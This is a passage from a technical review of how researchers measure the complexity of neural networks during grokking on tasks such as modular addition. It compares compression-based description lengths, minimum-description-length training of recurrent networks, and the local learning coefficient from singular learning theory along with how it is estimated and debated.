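The regularizer has three components. The first is ordinary weight decay. The second adds random noise to the weights each time the network computes its outputs, which stops the network from relying on their least significant digits. The third penalizes spectral entropy, the entropy H in the definition of effective rank, and so pushes each matrix toward using fewer directions.

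The noise is there because weight decay alone removes few bits. A positive weight with maximum size 1 and precision 0.001 can hold log2(1,000), or about 10, bits. Halving the maximum size saves one bit, while making the precision ten times coarser saves 3.3. DeMoss and colleagues found that networks trained with weight decay kept information in the fine digits of their weights.

Their regularizer caused grokking and produced the most compressible networks in their comparison. The compressibility is partly a result of the design, since the penalty lowers the same quantity that the compression procedure uses. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the entropy penalty from that of the noise, so it gives little evidence on whether low rank makes networks generalize earlier.

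### How much depends on the compressor

The rise and fall weakens or disappears with a weaker compressor. When DeMoss and colleagues ran bzip2 on the weights without truncation or rounding, the file size barely changed during training, apart from a slight dip around the time of generalization. Rounding without truncation gave estimates about twice as large as the full procedure did. The rise and fall was still visible in networks trained with the full regularizer, but not in those trained on addition and subtraction with weight decay alone. Someone using only rounding would have concluded that grokking on these two tasks involves no simplification.

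So the sensitivity comes largely from deleting weak directions, and the measure has the same weaknesses as effective rank. Truncating a 128 × 128 matrix saves space only if fewer than 64 directions are kept, and every matrix in the network that Zhang, Chan and colleagues found by sampling had an effective rank above 80. The procedure could shorten that network's description only by rounding, and would probably give it a much longer description than an ordinary grokked network that computes the same answers.

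Even the best estimates are far above the length of the rule. DeMoss and colleagues report compression 30 to 40 times better than naive approaches. By a rough count from the published layer sizes, the one-layer transformer has 226,000 weights, or 7.2 million bits at 32 bits each. If naive compression hardly shrinks the weights, the full procedure would reduce them to about 200,000 bits. A table of the training answers for addition, covering 20% of the pairs, takes 17,400 bits.

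This is why the measure can't yet guarantee generalization. DeMoss and colleagues use a bound in which, with probability 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + √((K + 2 log K + log(1/δ)) / 2n)

where K is the description length of the network and n the number of training examples. The bound is vacuous if it exceeds 1, since no error rate can. To avoid that with 2,554 examples, K has to be below about 5,100 bits, or 2 bits per example. A table of answers needs 6.82 bits per example, so the bound never certifies one. At 200,000 bits, it allows an error rate of up to about 6, or 600%. All the bounds DeMoss and colleagues computed were vacuous, though their regularizer came closest to a useful one.

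The problem is the compression, because the rule itself is short enough to give a nontrivial bound. If Pearce and colleagues had fitted their 640-bit network for addition modulo 67 to 30% of the pairs, the same formula with δ = 5% would limit its test error to about 50%, ignoring the few bits needed to describe its fixed inputs.

### Counting linear pieces

Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023), in *Grokking as Compression*, measure the complexity of the function a network computes, without using its weights. A network of rectifier units divides its inputs into regions and acts as a linear map inside each one, so more regions mean a more complicated function. The paper's linear mapping number extends this count to networks with smooth units, which have no sharp regions.

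The linear mapping number is the effective rank of a matrix containing the connection between every pair of inputs, with ones on the diagonal. The connection between two inputs is computed by moving from one to the other along a straight line and recording the network's outputs at 21 evenly spaced points. A straight line is fitted to the recorded values of each output, and the connection is the average r² of these fits. A perfect line has an r² of 1, and a symmetric curve has an r² of 0. If the inputs fall into c equal groups, perfectly connected inside each group and unconnected between groups, the linear mapping number is c. For two inputs with a connection of 0.5, the singular values are 1.5 and 0.5 and the number is 1.75.

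Rescaling the weights doesn't change this measure if the network still computes the same function. A purely linear network scores 1, however large its weights. Multiplying the score by the size of one linear map gives a rough description length for the network rewritten as a list of such maps.

Liu, Zhong and Tegmark trained three-layer networks on 80% of the inputs for three tasks: addition modulo 31, composition of permutations of four objects, and bitwise XOR of two five-digit binary numbers. As the networks moved from memorization to generalization, the linear mapping number fell steadily and had a nearly linear relation to the test loss, while the weight norm's relation to it was more complicated.

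They computed the number from the first hidden layer to the output. For modular addition, when they started from the embedding or the second hidden layer instead, the number levelled off soon after memorization and gave no sign that generalization was coming. Choosing the informative layer was easy because they knew the outcome of the run. If nobody knows a network's solution, a flat curve could mean either that the network holds a lookup table or that the number was computed from the wrong layer. An untrained network also scores low, because it is close to linear.

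On XOR, the number rose again after generalization and then fell a second time, with turning points at 15 (5 × 3) and 20 (5 × 4). Liu, Zhong and Tegmark suggest that the network switches between two correct methods, one that treats all four combinations of two digits separately and one that treats (0, 1) and (1, 0) alike. They left this for later study, but if they are right, the measure can rise by a third when a network switches from one general algorithm to another.

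### Scoring small blocks of weights

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence*, estimate Kolmogorov complexity from tables of how often each small pattern appears in the output of a huge number of very small programs. By a theorem of algorithmic information theory, a pattern that random programs frequently print has a short description, and its complexity is approximately −log2 of its frequency.

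Their procedure sorts each layer's weights into four equal-sized groups by value and replaces each weight with its group number. It then cuts the resulting matrix into 4 × 4 blocks and adds up the complexity of each distinct block plus log2 of the number of times it occurs. A block that occurs 1,000 times adds only about 10 bits more than a block that occurs once. Because the weights are grouped separately within each layer, shrinking all of a layer's weights by the same factor doesn't change the score. Unlike DeMoss and colleagues' procedure, this one doesn't test whether the simplified network still gives the right answers, so its score measures patterns in the weights rather than the length of a description known to work.

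Zhang, Shen and colleagues trained a 48-layer transformer on arithmetic modulo 97. The score stayed high during memorization, dropped sharply between steps 1,000 and 10,000 as the network generalized, and was lowest at step 100,000. It remained high in a random-label control, which the other compression studies lack. Shuffling the weights of a generalizing network returned the score almost to its starting level, so the score depends on how the weights are arranged as well as their sizes. Changing the number of groups or the block size changed the score's scale but not when it dropped.

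The effective rank, the stable rank and the nuclear norm all fell sharply at the same time as the score, which suggests that in this network the tables add little to measures that are easier to compute. The paper also describes the network inconsistently. One analysis refers to a 12-layer model, although the network has 48 layers, and one passage mentions over 1.5 billion parameters, although the published layer sizes imply about 150 million. The paper also found that the network's middle layers could be skipped almost without loss, so part of the fall in the score may come from weight decay shrinking layers that the network had stopped using.

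### Training for a short description

*Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (Lan, Geyer and colleagues, 2021) uses description length as the training objective for recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time and carry a memory from step to step. Training minimizes the number of bits needed to describe the network plus the number needed to encode the data with it.

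Lan, Geyer and colleagues encode a network by listing its units, their types and their connections, and by writing every weight as a fraction. A whole number takes one bit more than twice its number of binary digits, so the weight 2/5 takes 13 bits including the sign. The length jumps whenever a weight changes, which rules out gradient descent. They instead kept a population of 125,000 networks, randomly altered units, connections and weights for 25,000 generations, and let networks with shorter total description lengths replace the others.

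One task was to predict the next symbol in strings such as aaabbb, which have some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. The researchers trained on 500 strings with up to 22 a's and tested on the next thousand lengths. The best network had one hidden unit, which counts up by 1 for each a and down by 1 for each b, and the network predicts the end of the string when the count reaches zero. Because the network is so small, the researchers could trace its values through a string of any length and prove that it gives the right probabilities for all of them, to within a millionth. Such a proof is the strongest form of mechanistic confirmation, and it covers more strings than any test set could include.

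They gave a similar proof for binary addition. After training on all 400 pairs of numbers up to 20, the network stored the carried digit in one unit and could add numbers of any size. The best standard recurrent network got 79.4% of the test pairs right.

To find out whether the objective or the search method was responsible, they repeated the search on the a-and-b task with other objectives. The lowest possible test loss was 0.258 bits per symbol:

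| Objective | Hidden units | Connections | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network length only | 0 | 0 | 1.585 |
| Fit to the data only | 126 | 299 | infinite |
| Fit plus sum of absolute weights | 6 | 23 | 0.553 |
| Fit plus sum of squared weights | 6 | 33 | infinite |
| Fit plus network length | 1 | 7 | 0.258 |

On one task, a penalty on description length led to the exact rule, while a penalty on squared weights, which weight decay approximates, left the loss infinite. The loss is infinite if the network gives zero probability to something that occurs.

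The search failed on strings with two kinds of brackets, which need a memory of the order in which brackets opened. It ended with a network that was right at 99.3% of steps, but missed a hand-built network with a correct memory and a smaller total description length (147,804 against 148,497). Lan, Geyer and colleagues also used test results to choose which networks to report. When they used training results instead, only one network fell from perfect accuracy, to 97.6%.

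In later work by the group, Lan, Chemla and Katzir built by hand an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, that solves the a-and-b task exactly, then computed several training objectives at nearby weight settings. Under the penalties on absolute or squared weights, some nearby settings with worse solutions scored better than the correct network, so training would move away from it. Under the length penalty, the correct network scored best. The comparison covers only a flat slice through the space of weights, so it shows that the usual penalties fail but not that no setting elsewhere scores better under the length penalty. Their best LSTM trained in the ordinary way made its first mistake at 73 a's.

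Small weights can store a lot of information, which is one reason the usual penalties fail. A single weight between 0 and 1 with 26,100 binary digits could hold the whole training table for modulus 113 and add less than 1 to the squared norm. A standard 32-bit weight can't hold that much, and Lan, Chemla and Katzir concede that gradient descent would probably not find such weights. The same effect is more plausible when the information is spread over many thousands of weights.

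Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, extended the comparison to six formal languages. They tested each network on every string up to a set length, weighted by its true probability, so that rare strings counted too. Only the length penalty consistently kept a correct network or a shorter one close to it. In two tasks, though, it chose a network that was slightly wrong:

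| Task | Network | Length | Bits for training data | Total | Test loss above optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two kinds of brackets | Hand-built | 579 | 2,122 | 2,701 | 0% |
| Two kinds of brackets | Found by the search | 327 | 2,130 | 2,457 | 2.0% |
| Small fragment of English | Hand-built | 870 | 2,233 | 3,103 | 0% |
| Small fragment of English | Found by the search | 414 | 2,232 | 2,646 | 2.0% |

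The hand-built networks are longer than they need to be, and the search found much shorter networks that fit the training data about as well. For the brackets, the correct network encodes the data in 9 fewer bits but takes 252 more bits to describe. If that saving grew in proportion to the data, it would take nearly 30 times as many strings for this correct network to have the shorter total description. The other penalties did much worse on the English fragment. Test loss was 13% above the optimum with absolute weights, 21% with squared weights and 39% with neither. Abudy and colleagues ran each setting with one seed.

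### The choice of language

The choice of general-purpose programming language changes the length of the shortest description by at most a constant, the length of a translator from one language to the other. That constant is negligible for a string of a billion bits, but it can easily exceed the length of a rule of a few hundred bits. The codes that researchers apply to networks are not general-purpose languages, so the bound need not hold for them.

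The fractional code of Lan and his co-workers stores 0.1 as 1/10, which takes 13 bits, and the smaller weight 0.02234 as 1,117/50,000, which takes 57. Under a penalty on squared weights, the order is reversed, and the penalty for 0.02234 is 20 times smaller than for 0.1. When Abudy and colleagues continued training a correct a-and-b network by gradient descent without regularization, its length rose from 274 to about 5,500 bits, yet its test loss remained within 0.2% of the optimum. The weights had drifted to nearby values whose fractions have larger numerators and denominators. A code that counts every digit needs a tolerance like the one DeMoss and colleagues use, because otherwise the measured length will increase twentyfold for almost the same function.

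Zhang, Shen and colleagues built a simplified model in which the code favours one rule over another. The model represents arithmetic by a p × p grid of coefficients, one for each pair of frequencies of the two inputs. Each nonzero coefficient takes log2(p²) bits for its position plus the bits for its value. Addition modulo p needs only the p coefficients on the diagonal. For p = 97 and 32-bit values, that is about 4,400 bits, against 425,000 for a full grid. The 9,409 answers take only 62,100 bits to list, so this code makes a table about seven times longer than necessary. Multiplication has an equally short rule, but its coefficients don't lie on the diagonal unless the numbers are reordered first. The drop in complexity in this model also results from a penalty on nonzero coefficients that the researchers built in, and they present the model as an illustration, not as a proof about transformers.

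Grünwald and Roos describe codes that don't encode the parameters. One encodes each example using a model fitted to the earlier ones, and the total number of bits is the description length. For modular addition, it would use about 6.82 bits per answer until the network generalizes and very few after that. This avoids an arbitrary choice of how to encode the weights, but the result describes the training procedure rather than one particular trained network.

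Description length depends as much on a language's built-in functions as on how it writes numbers. For the task with two kinds of brackets, Abudy and colleagues let the search use units that compute a remainder modulo 3, because the hand-built solution relies on them. A language with a unit for remainders modulo 113 would reduce modular addition to a few weights, and the Fourier method that trained transformers use would then look needlessly complicated. For a task whose rule is unknown, nobody knows in advance which units the language should include.

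## The local learning coefficient: what it measures and how it is estimated

The local learning coefficient (LLC) depends on how much a network's weights can vary before the loss rises, whereas a description length depends on the code chosen for the weights. Sumio Watanabe developed the mathematics behind the LLC, singular learning theory, for Bayesian statistics. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted the theory to a single trained network and proposed a practical way to estimate the LLC.

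### Volume at a given tolerance

Suppose a network's weights w* are at a minimum of the loss. Draw a small ball around w*, and let V(ε) be the volume of the weight settings in the ball whose loss exceeds the loss at w* by less than ε. For small ε, Watanabe's theory gives

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the LLC, c is a constant, and the multiplicity m is a positive integer. If m is 1, halving the tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ, so it takes λ more bits to pick out the acceptable settings. In the table's small examples, x and y are weights and the minimum is at zero.

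| Loss near the minimum | Volume below ε | LLC |
|---|---|---|
| x² | 2√ε | 1/2 |
| x⁴ | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |
| x², plus a weight y with no effect, from −1 to 1 | 4√ε | 1/2 |
| x² + y² | πε | 1 |
| x²y², both weights from −1 to 1 | 4√ε (1 + ½ ln(1/ε)) | 1/2, with m = 2 |
| Sum of d squares | proportional to ε^(d/2) | d/2 |

If the loss is x², lowering the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 shrinks the width of the acceptable range for x from 0.2 to 0.02. If the loss is x⁴, the width shrinks only from 0.63 to 0.2. A weight with no effect on the loss adds nothing to the LLC. The loss x²y² arises when a network multiplies two weights whose product should be zero. Its two valleys, x = 0 and y = 0, cross at the origin, and the crossing adds the logarithmic factor.

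In classical statistics, each weight setting gives a different model and the loss curves upward in every direction from a minimum. Every minimum then has an LLC of d/2, where d is the number of weights, so the LLC can't distinguish between solutions. In neural networks, many weight settings compute the same function, so the LLC can be far below d/2. A lookup table should need precise values for many weights, because each stored answer adds a constraint, while a rule should leave more weights free.

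The definition of the local learning coefficient uses the average loss over every input the task can produce. A lookup table fails on most of those inputs, so it is usually not at a minimum of that loss. In practice, researchers use the loss on the training examples, which treats the training set as the whole task. The resulting estimate measures how precisely the weights must be set to fit those examples.

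### Why rescaling leaves it unchanged

Measuring the weight x in units ten times larger turns the loss x² into 100u², where u = x/10. The curvature rises from 2 to 200, and the acceptable range shrinks from 2√ε to 0.2√ε. The exponent of ε is still 1/2, so the LLC is the same.

Lau and colleagues prove this for any change of variables that is smooth in both directions. Such a change multiplies small volumes near w* by a factor that stays between two positive constants, so it can't alter the exponent of V(ε) as ε goes to zero. Rescaling a rectifier unit is one example. It doesn't change the LLC, although it can alter the weight norm, the sharpness and the effective rank. The exponent can change if the inverse isn't smooth. With u = x³, whose inverse is not smooth at zero, the loss x² becomes |u|^(2/3) and the exponent rises from 1/2 to 3/2.

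The invariance holds only in the limit of small ε, since the volume at any fixed tolerance changes. The LLC also doesn't reflect real differences in width, so a wide bowl and a narrow one get the same value.

### Loss against complexity

A Bayesian learner does not settle on one weight setting. It gives each setting a probability proportional to its prior probability times exp(−nL(w)), where L is the average loss on n training examples. The free energy of a basin is minus the logarithm of the total over that basin, and a lower free energy means a higher probability. Settings whose loss is much more than 1/n above the minimum contribute little, which leaves a volume of about V(1/n), proportional to n^(−λ). The free energy is therefore approximately

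n·L + λ log n

where L is now the loss at the minimum. Suppose one basin has a loss of 0 and an LLC of 500, and another has a loss of 0.01 and an LLC of 100. With natural logarithms, their free energies are:

| Training examples | Loss 0, LLC 500 | Loss 0.01, LLC 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,454 | 701 |
| 100,000 | 5,756 | 2,151 |
| 527,000 | 6,588 | 6,588 |
| 1,000,000 | 6,908 | 11,382 |

The learner selects the simpler basin until n reaches about 527,000, then the more accurate one. If both basins fit the training data perfectly, as a lookup table and a rule can, the first term is zero for both, so the learner selects the one with the lower LLC at every value of n in the table.

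Watanabe also proved that a Bayesian learner's average loss on new examples is about L + λ/n. By this formula, the two basins predict equally well at 40,000 examples, where 500/40,000 = 0.01 + 100/40,000, and the accurate basin predicts better above that. Between 40,000 and 527,000 examples, the learner therefore favours the basin that predicts slightly worse.

These results describe Bayesian learning. Lau and colleagues suspect that gradient descent has a similar preference for low LLC, but nobody has proved it.

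### A code whose excess length is λ log n

The code with the shortest average length uses the true probabilities of the data. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) prove that there is a two-part code whose excess length over this ideal is λ log n − (m − 1) log log n, plus a term that does not grow with the number of examples n. Here λ, the learning coefficient, is the lowest LLC among the weight settings that reproduce the true probabilities. For 3,830 examples, the leading term is about 1,190 bits if λ is 100 and 5,950 bits if λ is 500.

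The code works as follows:

1. The sender and receiver share the network's architecture. They agree on a finite list of probability distributions such that every distribution the network can produce is within a tolerance ε of one on the list.
2. Each entry gets a code whose length is minus the logarithm of the share of weight space that approximately produces it. Distributions that the network can produce in many ways get short codes.
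3. The sender transmits the entry closest to the best fit, then the data encoded with it.
4. The tolerance is proportional to 1/n, about the finest difference that n examples can detect.

The chosen entry then occupies a volume proportional to n^(−λ), which costs λ log n bits when the logarithm has base 2.

The theorem assumes independent examples, finitely many possible outcomes, and a network that can reproduce the true distribution exactly. It also requires every distribution in the model to give every outcome at least some fixed positive probability. Modular addition breaks these conditions because the exact rule gives wrong answers zero probability, which a softmax output never does. The theorem applies at best to a slightly noisy version of the task.

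It also describes a code for the data rather than a way to compress one trained network. For the second problem, Urdshals and colleagues give a less formal argument about rounding each weight to a grid. If a grid cell can be as large as the low-loss region, each of the d weights needs about (λ/d) log2(1/ε) bits. But a cell with the same volume as the low-loss region may not fit inside it. Suppose a model has two weights, x and y, with y between −1 and 1, a loss of x², and a tolerance of 0.0001. The low-loss region has an area of 0.04, the same as a square cell of side 0.2. Rounding x to that grid can move it by 0.1, which raises the loss to 0.01, a hundred times the tolerance. The link between the LLC and rounding therefore needs experimental support, and experiments on the Pythia language models provide some.

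### Estimating the LLC with noisy gradient steps

Nobody can compute V(ε) directly for a network with thousands of weights. Lau and colleagues instead sample weight settings near the solution, with probability proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

and estimate the LLC as

nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at w*)

The first term in the exponent gives more weight to settings with low loss, and the inverse temperature β sets how strongly. Lau and colleagues use β = 1/log n. The second term keeps the samples close to w*, and γ sets its strength.

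The formula reproduces the small cases above. Without the restoring term, the average of nβx² under this distribution is exactly 1/2 for any nβ. The average of nβx⁴ is 1/4, and a weight with no effect contributes zero.

To draw the samples, Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with added noise:

1. Start at w* and compute the gradient of the loss on a small batch of examples.
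2. Change the weights by (s/2) × (−nβ × gradient + γ(w* − w)), where s is the step size, and add random noise of variance s to every weight.
3. Record the loss on the batch and repeat for thousands of steps.
4. Discard the early steps, before the loss has levelled off, and average the rest.
5. Subtract the loss at w* and multiply by nβ.

Each step costs about as much as a training step. The settings affect the result in different ways:

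| Setting | Role | If too low | If too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step size s | Sets how far each step moves | The samples don't spread out, and the estimate is too low | The sampler becomes unstable, and the estimate is too high or the run fails |
| Number of steps | Gives the sampler time to settle | The estimate is too low | The run takes longer than necessary |
| Restoring strength γ | Keeps the samples near w* | The sampler can leave the basin | The pull hides the shape of the loss |
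| Inverse temperature β | Sets the scale of loss differences that count | The samples cover a wider, coarser region | The samples stay close to w* and pick up finer detail |

### How the settings change the answer

The restoring term biases the estimate. If the loss along one direction is kx²/2, its true contribution to the LLC is 1/2 for any positive curvature k. Under perfect sampling, the estimator gives half of nβk/(nβk + γ). For the 3,830 training pairs of addition modulo 113, nβ is about 464, and the contributions are:

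| Curvature k | γ = 1 | γ = 10 | γ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.499 | 0.489 | 0.411 |
| 0.01 | 0.411 | 0.159 | 0.022 |
| 0.0001 | 0.022 | 0.002 | 0.0002 |

In effect, the estimator counts the directions in which the loss curves strongly enough to outweigh the pull of the restoring term. Lau and colleagues prove that the estimate tracks the free energy of the version of the basin with the restoring term. They conjecture that this version has the same learning coefficient as the original basin, and their experiments support this.

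The formula multiplies errors in the average loss by nβ, so even small errors matter. An error of 0.001 shifts the estimate by 0.46 with 3,830 examples and by 72 with a million.

Lau and colleagues found the step size to be the most important setting. They recommend checking it with a related sampling method that rejects inaccurate steps, and aiming for an average acceptance rate of 0.90 to 0.95. The recorded loss should be flat before averaging starts, since even a slow upward slope can mean that the coefficient is seriously underestimated. The right settings also depend on network size. Their step size fell from 5 × 10⁻⁷ for networks with about a thousand weights to 2 × 10⁻⁸ for networks with 100 million, and the number of steps rose from 10,000 to 50,000.

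### Solutions that are not minima

The true LLC can't be negative, but its estimate can be if the sampler finds parameters with a lower loss than w*, either because w* was not a minimum or because the sampler moved into a lower-loss basin. Smaller steps, shorter runs or a stronger pull toward w* (a larger γ) can remove the negative value, but they can also stop the sampler from exploring the basin. Lau and colleagues recommend keeping γ between 1 and 10, lowering the step size and lengthening the run.

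Grokking experiments are especially prone to this problem, because the weights are still changing while a network moves from memorization to generalization. Weight decay creates another mismatch, because the sampler usually leaves out the weight penalty. With the softmax loss, there may be no minimum at all once the network gets every training answer right, because scaling up the scores keeps lowering the loss.

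Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, explain why estimates can still be usable. They split the distribution of a text's tokens into patterns of different strengths and show that, under certain assumptions, the estimate hardly responds to patterns below a threshold. The estimate then describes the loss for a simplified distribution without the weak patterns, and w* may be close to a minimum of that loss. In their account, β controls how weak a pattern can be and still noticeably affect the estimate. Ignoring weak patterns makes the estimate more reliable but limits what it can detect, since a string that a language model memorized from a few rare examples could fall below the threshold.

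### Agreement with known values

Testing the estimator requires networks whose true LLC is known, and the largest such networks are deep linear ones, whose layers multiply into one matrix. Miki Aoyagi published a formula for their learning coefficient in 2024. For a network with 100 inputs, one hidden layer of 100 units and 100 outputs, which has 20,000 weights, the formula gives:

| Rank of the true matrix | Learning coefficient | Share of d/2 |
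|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,750 | 38% |
| 10 | 3,987.5 | 40% |
| 50 | 4,687.5 | 47% |
| 100 | 5,000 | 50% |

A lower rank gives a lower coefficient, as it should, but even a network that outputs only zeros has a coefficient of 3,750. The coefficient is therefore informative only for comparing networks of the same shape.

Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, compared the estimator with Aoyagi's formula on hundreds of randomly built linear networks with up to 100 million weights. The estimates closely matched the formula's values, even when they trained the networks first instead of starting at a known solution. The formula gives the lowest LLC among the best solutions, so the comparison assumes that a randomly chosen solution has about the same LLC.

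They also tracked the estimate while a linear network trained. The estimate rose each time the loss dropped and the network's matrix gained rank. The network therefore became more complex as it became more accurate, whereas a network that replaces a lookup table with a general rule becomes simpler.

The evidence is weaker for networks with rectifiers. On a network with ten inputs, ten outputs and two hidden layers of 20 units, Furman and Lau compared SGLD with a slower method that uses every example at each step and corrects its numerical errors. The two methods gave almost identical estimates for training sets of 100 to 100,000 examples, but both use the same formula, and nobody knows the true LLC of that network.

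Furman and Lau also tested whether the estimate keeps the LLC's invariance to rescaling. They rescaled two layers of a rectifier network by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude, and the estimate stayed constant. This required setting a separate step size for each layer by hand to match the rescaling. In an ordinary network the right step sizes are unknown, so the sampler has to learn them. The restoring term could also break the invariance, because it depends on distance in weight space, which rescaling changes.

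Lau and colleagues applied the estimator to an 18-layer image classifier trained on CIFAR10. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and stronger momentum were each associated with a lower LLC and higher test accuracy, though the training loss was near zero in most runs. They tuned the sampler once for each group of runs and manually removed the rare estimates that were negative or diverged. They regard the values as useful only for comparing networks in the same setting. All the networks had also learned from real labels, so the experiment tests how well the LLC ranks such networks but not whether it can tell a memorized lookup table from a general algorithm.

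### Does singular learning theory explain generalization?

On the forum LessWrong, Joar Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argued that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalize. A preference for low LLC helps only if functions with a low LLC are the ones that humans would call simple, and Skalse points out that this depends on how the model turns weights into functions. He gives the example of a model with 15 weights:

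f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

If the only training example is f(1) = 1, the functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit, and the constant is the simplest. Skalse argues that the learner would be biased toward x⁴, because x⁴ fixes one weight while the constant fixes five and so leaves fewer directions free.

The LLC is the same for all five functions in this example. With the single training example, it is 1/2. If the data cover many values of x, all five coefficients have to be right, and each contributes 1/2 whether its product should be 1 or 0, so every function has an LLC of 5/2. The preference for x⁴ appears only in the multiplicity, which is 11 for x⁴ and 7 for the constant, and affects only the smaller log log n term.

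Lau and colleagues provide a cleaner example in their reply to Skalse. Their model has one weight w between 0 and 1 and computes

w⁸ × (a simple function) + (1 − w⁸) × (a random lookup table)

Near the lookup table, at w = 0, the loss grows like w¹⁶, so the LLC is 1/16. Near the simple function, at w = 1, it grows like (1 − w)², so the LLC is 1/2. The lookup table has the lower LLC, and a Bayesian learner would find it easier to reach. Lau and colleagues therefore describe the LLC as a measure of how hard a function is for a particular model to implement, whereas Kolmogorov complexity is meant to describe the function itself. They think the two measures may be linked in neural networks, whose weights act more like source code than like a parameter that interpolates between two fixed functions.

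Daniel Murfet, a co-author of that paper, replied to Skalse by separating two questions. The first is how a model with more weights than examples can generalize at all. Murfet thinks the theory comes close to answering this, apart from open issues about finite data and the difference between Bayesian learning and gradient descent. The second is why neural networks in particular generalize on real data. He agreed that the theory does not answer this, but said it reduces the problem to explaining why networks trained on such data have low learning coefficients. Skalse accepted that this reduction is not trivial and said Murfet had described his criticism exactly.

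Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objected to another of Skalse's claims, that the theory ignores how weights map to functions. The learning coefficient depends on that map, which is why Skalse could change the coefficient by choosing an odd map. Forré also pointed out that the λ/n formula is a result about generalization, although it applies to Bayesian learners with a lot of data.

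Skalse had also objected to the large-data limit, arguing that classical learning theory already shows that a learner with limited capacity generalizes given enough data, so the open problem is generalization from small training sets. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, an essay on the same debate, adds that the theory's errors at finite data could be very large in networks with many weights, and that its exact results assume exact singularities. For example, the loss x⁴ + 0.0001x² has an LLC of 1/2, because the second term dominates close to zero. But at any tolerance well above 10⁻⁸ it behaves like x⁴, with an exponent of 1/4, and an estimate from a few thousand examples would give about 1/4. That number may be more useful for comparing networks, but the theorems are stated in terms of the exact LLC. Murfet considers it an empirical question whether the large-data limit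 is valid, and reports that the free energy formula has worked surprisingly well with small datasets.

Another commenter gave a reason to expect neural networks to behave better than Skalse's polynomial. A rectifier network with one input computes a line with bends, and each hidden unit can place one bend. If the function needs fewer bends than the network has units, the spare units can move their bends without changing the output, which lowers the LLC. A rule with few bends therefore leaves many more units free than a table that needs a bend for every stored answer. Skalse replied that this is probably true of neural networks but depends on how one writes the functions in terms of weights. He believes that low LLC almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks, but objects that this is an additional assumption that the theory does not prove.

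## The local learning coefficient on modular arithmetic

Modular addition is a good test of whether rules have a lower LLC than tables in trained networks, because experimenters can replace the rule with random answers and change the modulus p to see how the complexity of each solution grows. A table that stores a fixed share of the pairs grows in proportion to p². The circle method stores a cosine and a sine for each number at each frequency, so its complexity should grow in proportion to p.

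### Growth with the modulus

Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023) made this comparison at a two-day hackathon, in *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*. They trained single-layer networks on addition modulo primes p up to 53, estimated the LLC with the sampler of Lau and colleagues, and averaged five runs per prime. Among networks that generalized, the estimate rose almost linearly with p, at about 8p.

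For the control, they trained the same kind of network on a random commutative operation, which gives (a, b) and (b, a) the same random answer. The modulus of a random operation need not be prime, so they used multiples of 5 up to 40. Up to p = 25, the estimates followed 0.8p² almost exactly, apart from a constant offset. Because they trained on 80% of the pairs, 0.8p² is also the number of training examples. The two trends give these values, ignoring the offset:

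| Modulus | Rule, 8p | Table, 0.8p² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 80 |
| 25 | 200 | 500 |
| 53 | 424 | 2,247 |
| 113 | 904 | 10,215 |

The rule's trend is measured only up to a modulus of 53 and the lookup table's only up to 25, so the last row is an extrapolation for both. The trends cross at a modulus of 10, below which the lookup table would be the simpler solution. Circuit efficiency predicts a similar crossing for the weight norm.

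The two series of experiments overlap only between p = 23 and p = 25. Above 25, the memorizing networks still had higher estimates than the generalizing ones, but the quadratic fit worsened. Panickssery and Vaintrob expect larger networks to restore the fit, since the number of weights in a fixed-width network grows in proportion to p, while the number of examples grows with p².

The match between the estimate and the number of examples is partly a coincidence. A commutative operation modulo 25 has only 325 unordered pairs of inputs, and a random 80% of the 625 ordered pairs (500 examples) covers about 308 of them. In the theory, each direction in which the loss curves adds 1/2 to the LLC, and storing one answer can fix several directions, so a stored answer need not add exactly 1. The quadratic growth is better evidence for the theory than the factor of 0.8.

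For the rule, Panickssery and Vaintrob give a theoretical minimum of 4p effective dimensions, which fits a network with a single frequency, since it needs a cosine and a sine for each of the p inputs and each of the p answers. The estimates were twice that. However, the post defines the learning coefficient as the effective dimension, which is twice the LLC as Lau and colleagues define it. If the plotted estimates follow the formula of Lau and colleagues, the minimum is 2p and the estimates are four times the minimum.

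### Several circuits with one coefficient

At p = 53, the trained networks contained between 4 and 7 circuits, one for each frequency, but their estimated local learning coefficients were within about 10% of each other. The rank of the embedding, by contrast, would be 8 with 4 circuits and 14 with 7.

Panickssery and Vaintrob explain the result with the geometry of crossing valleys. Suppose either of two circuits is enough to solve the task, and let x and y measure how far each one is from working. The loss then behaves like x²y², which has the same LLC as x² alone, so the spare circuit does not raise the LLC. If the network needs any two of its circuits, the LLC is that of two circuits, however many it has learned. Needing two circuits would also account for estimates of 8p instead of 4p.

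However, Nanda and colleagues showed by deleting single frequencies that real circuits are not fully interchangeable. Panickssery and Vaintrob acknowledge that a network with several circuits has a much lower loss than full interchangeability would imply. They expect the coefficient to be independent of the number of circuits only in a middle range of regularization. Under strong regularization, which makes the circuits small, they expect it to grow with the number of circuits.

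The work is also a forum post about a weekend project, and it leaves the derivation of the 4p minimum to a later post. The networks trained for a short time at a high learning rate, so those with primes above 50 had not fully converged. The estimates agree with theory only when the sampler settings are chosen appropriately. These settings can change an estimate by orders of magnitude, so agreement to within a factor of two is weak evidence. The difference between a straight line and a quadratic curve is stronger evidence, because poorly chosen settings would be less likely to produce it.

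### Estimates during training

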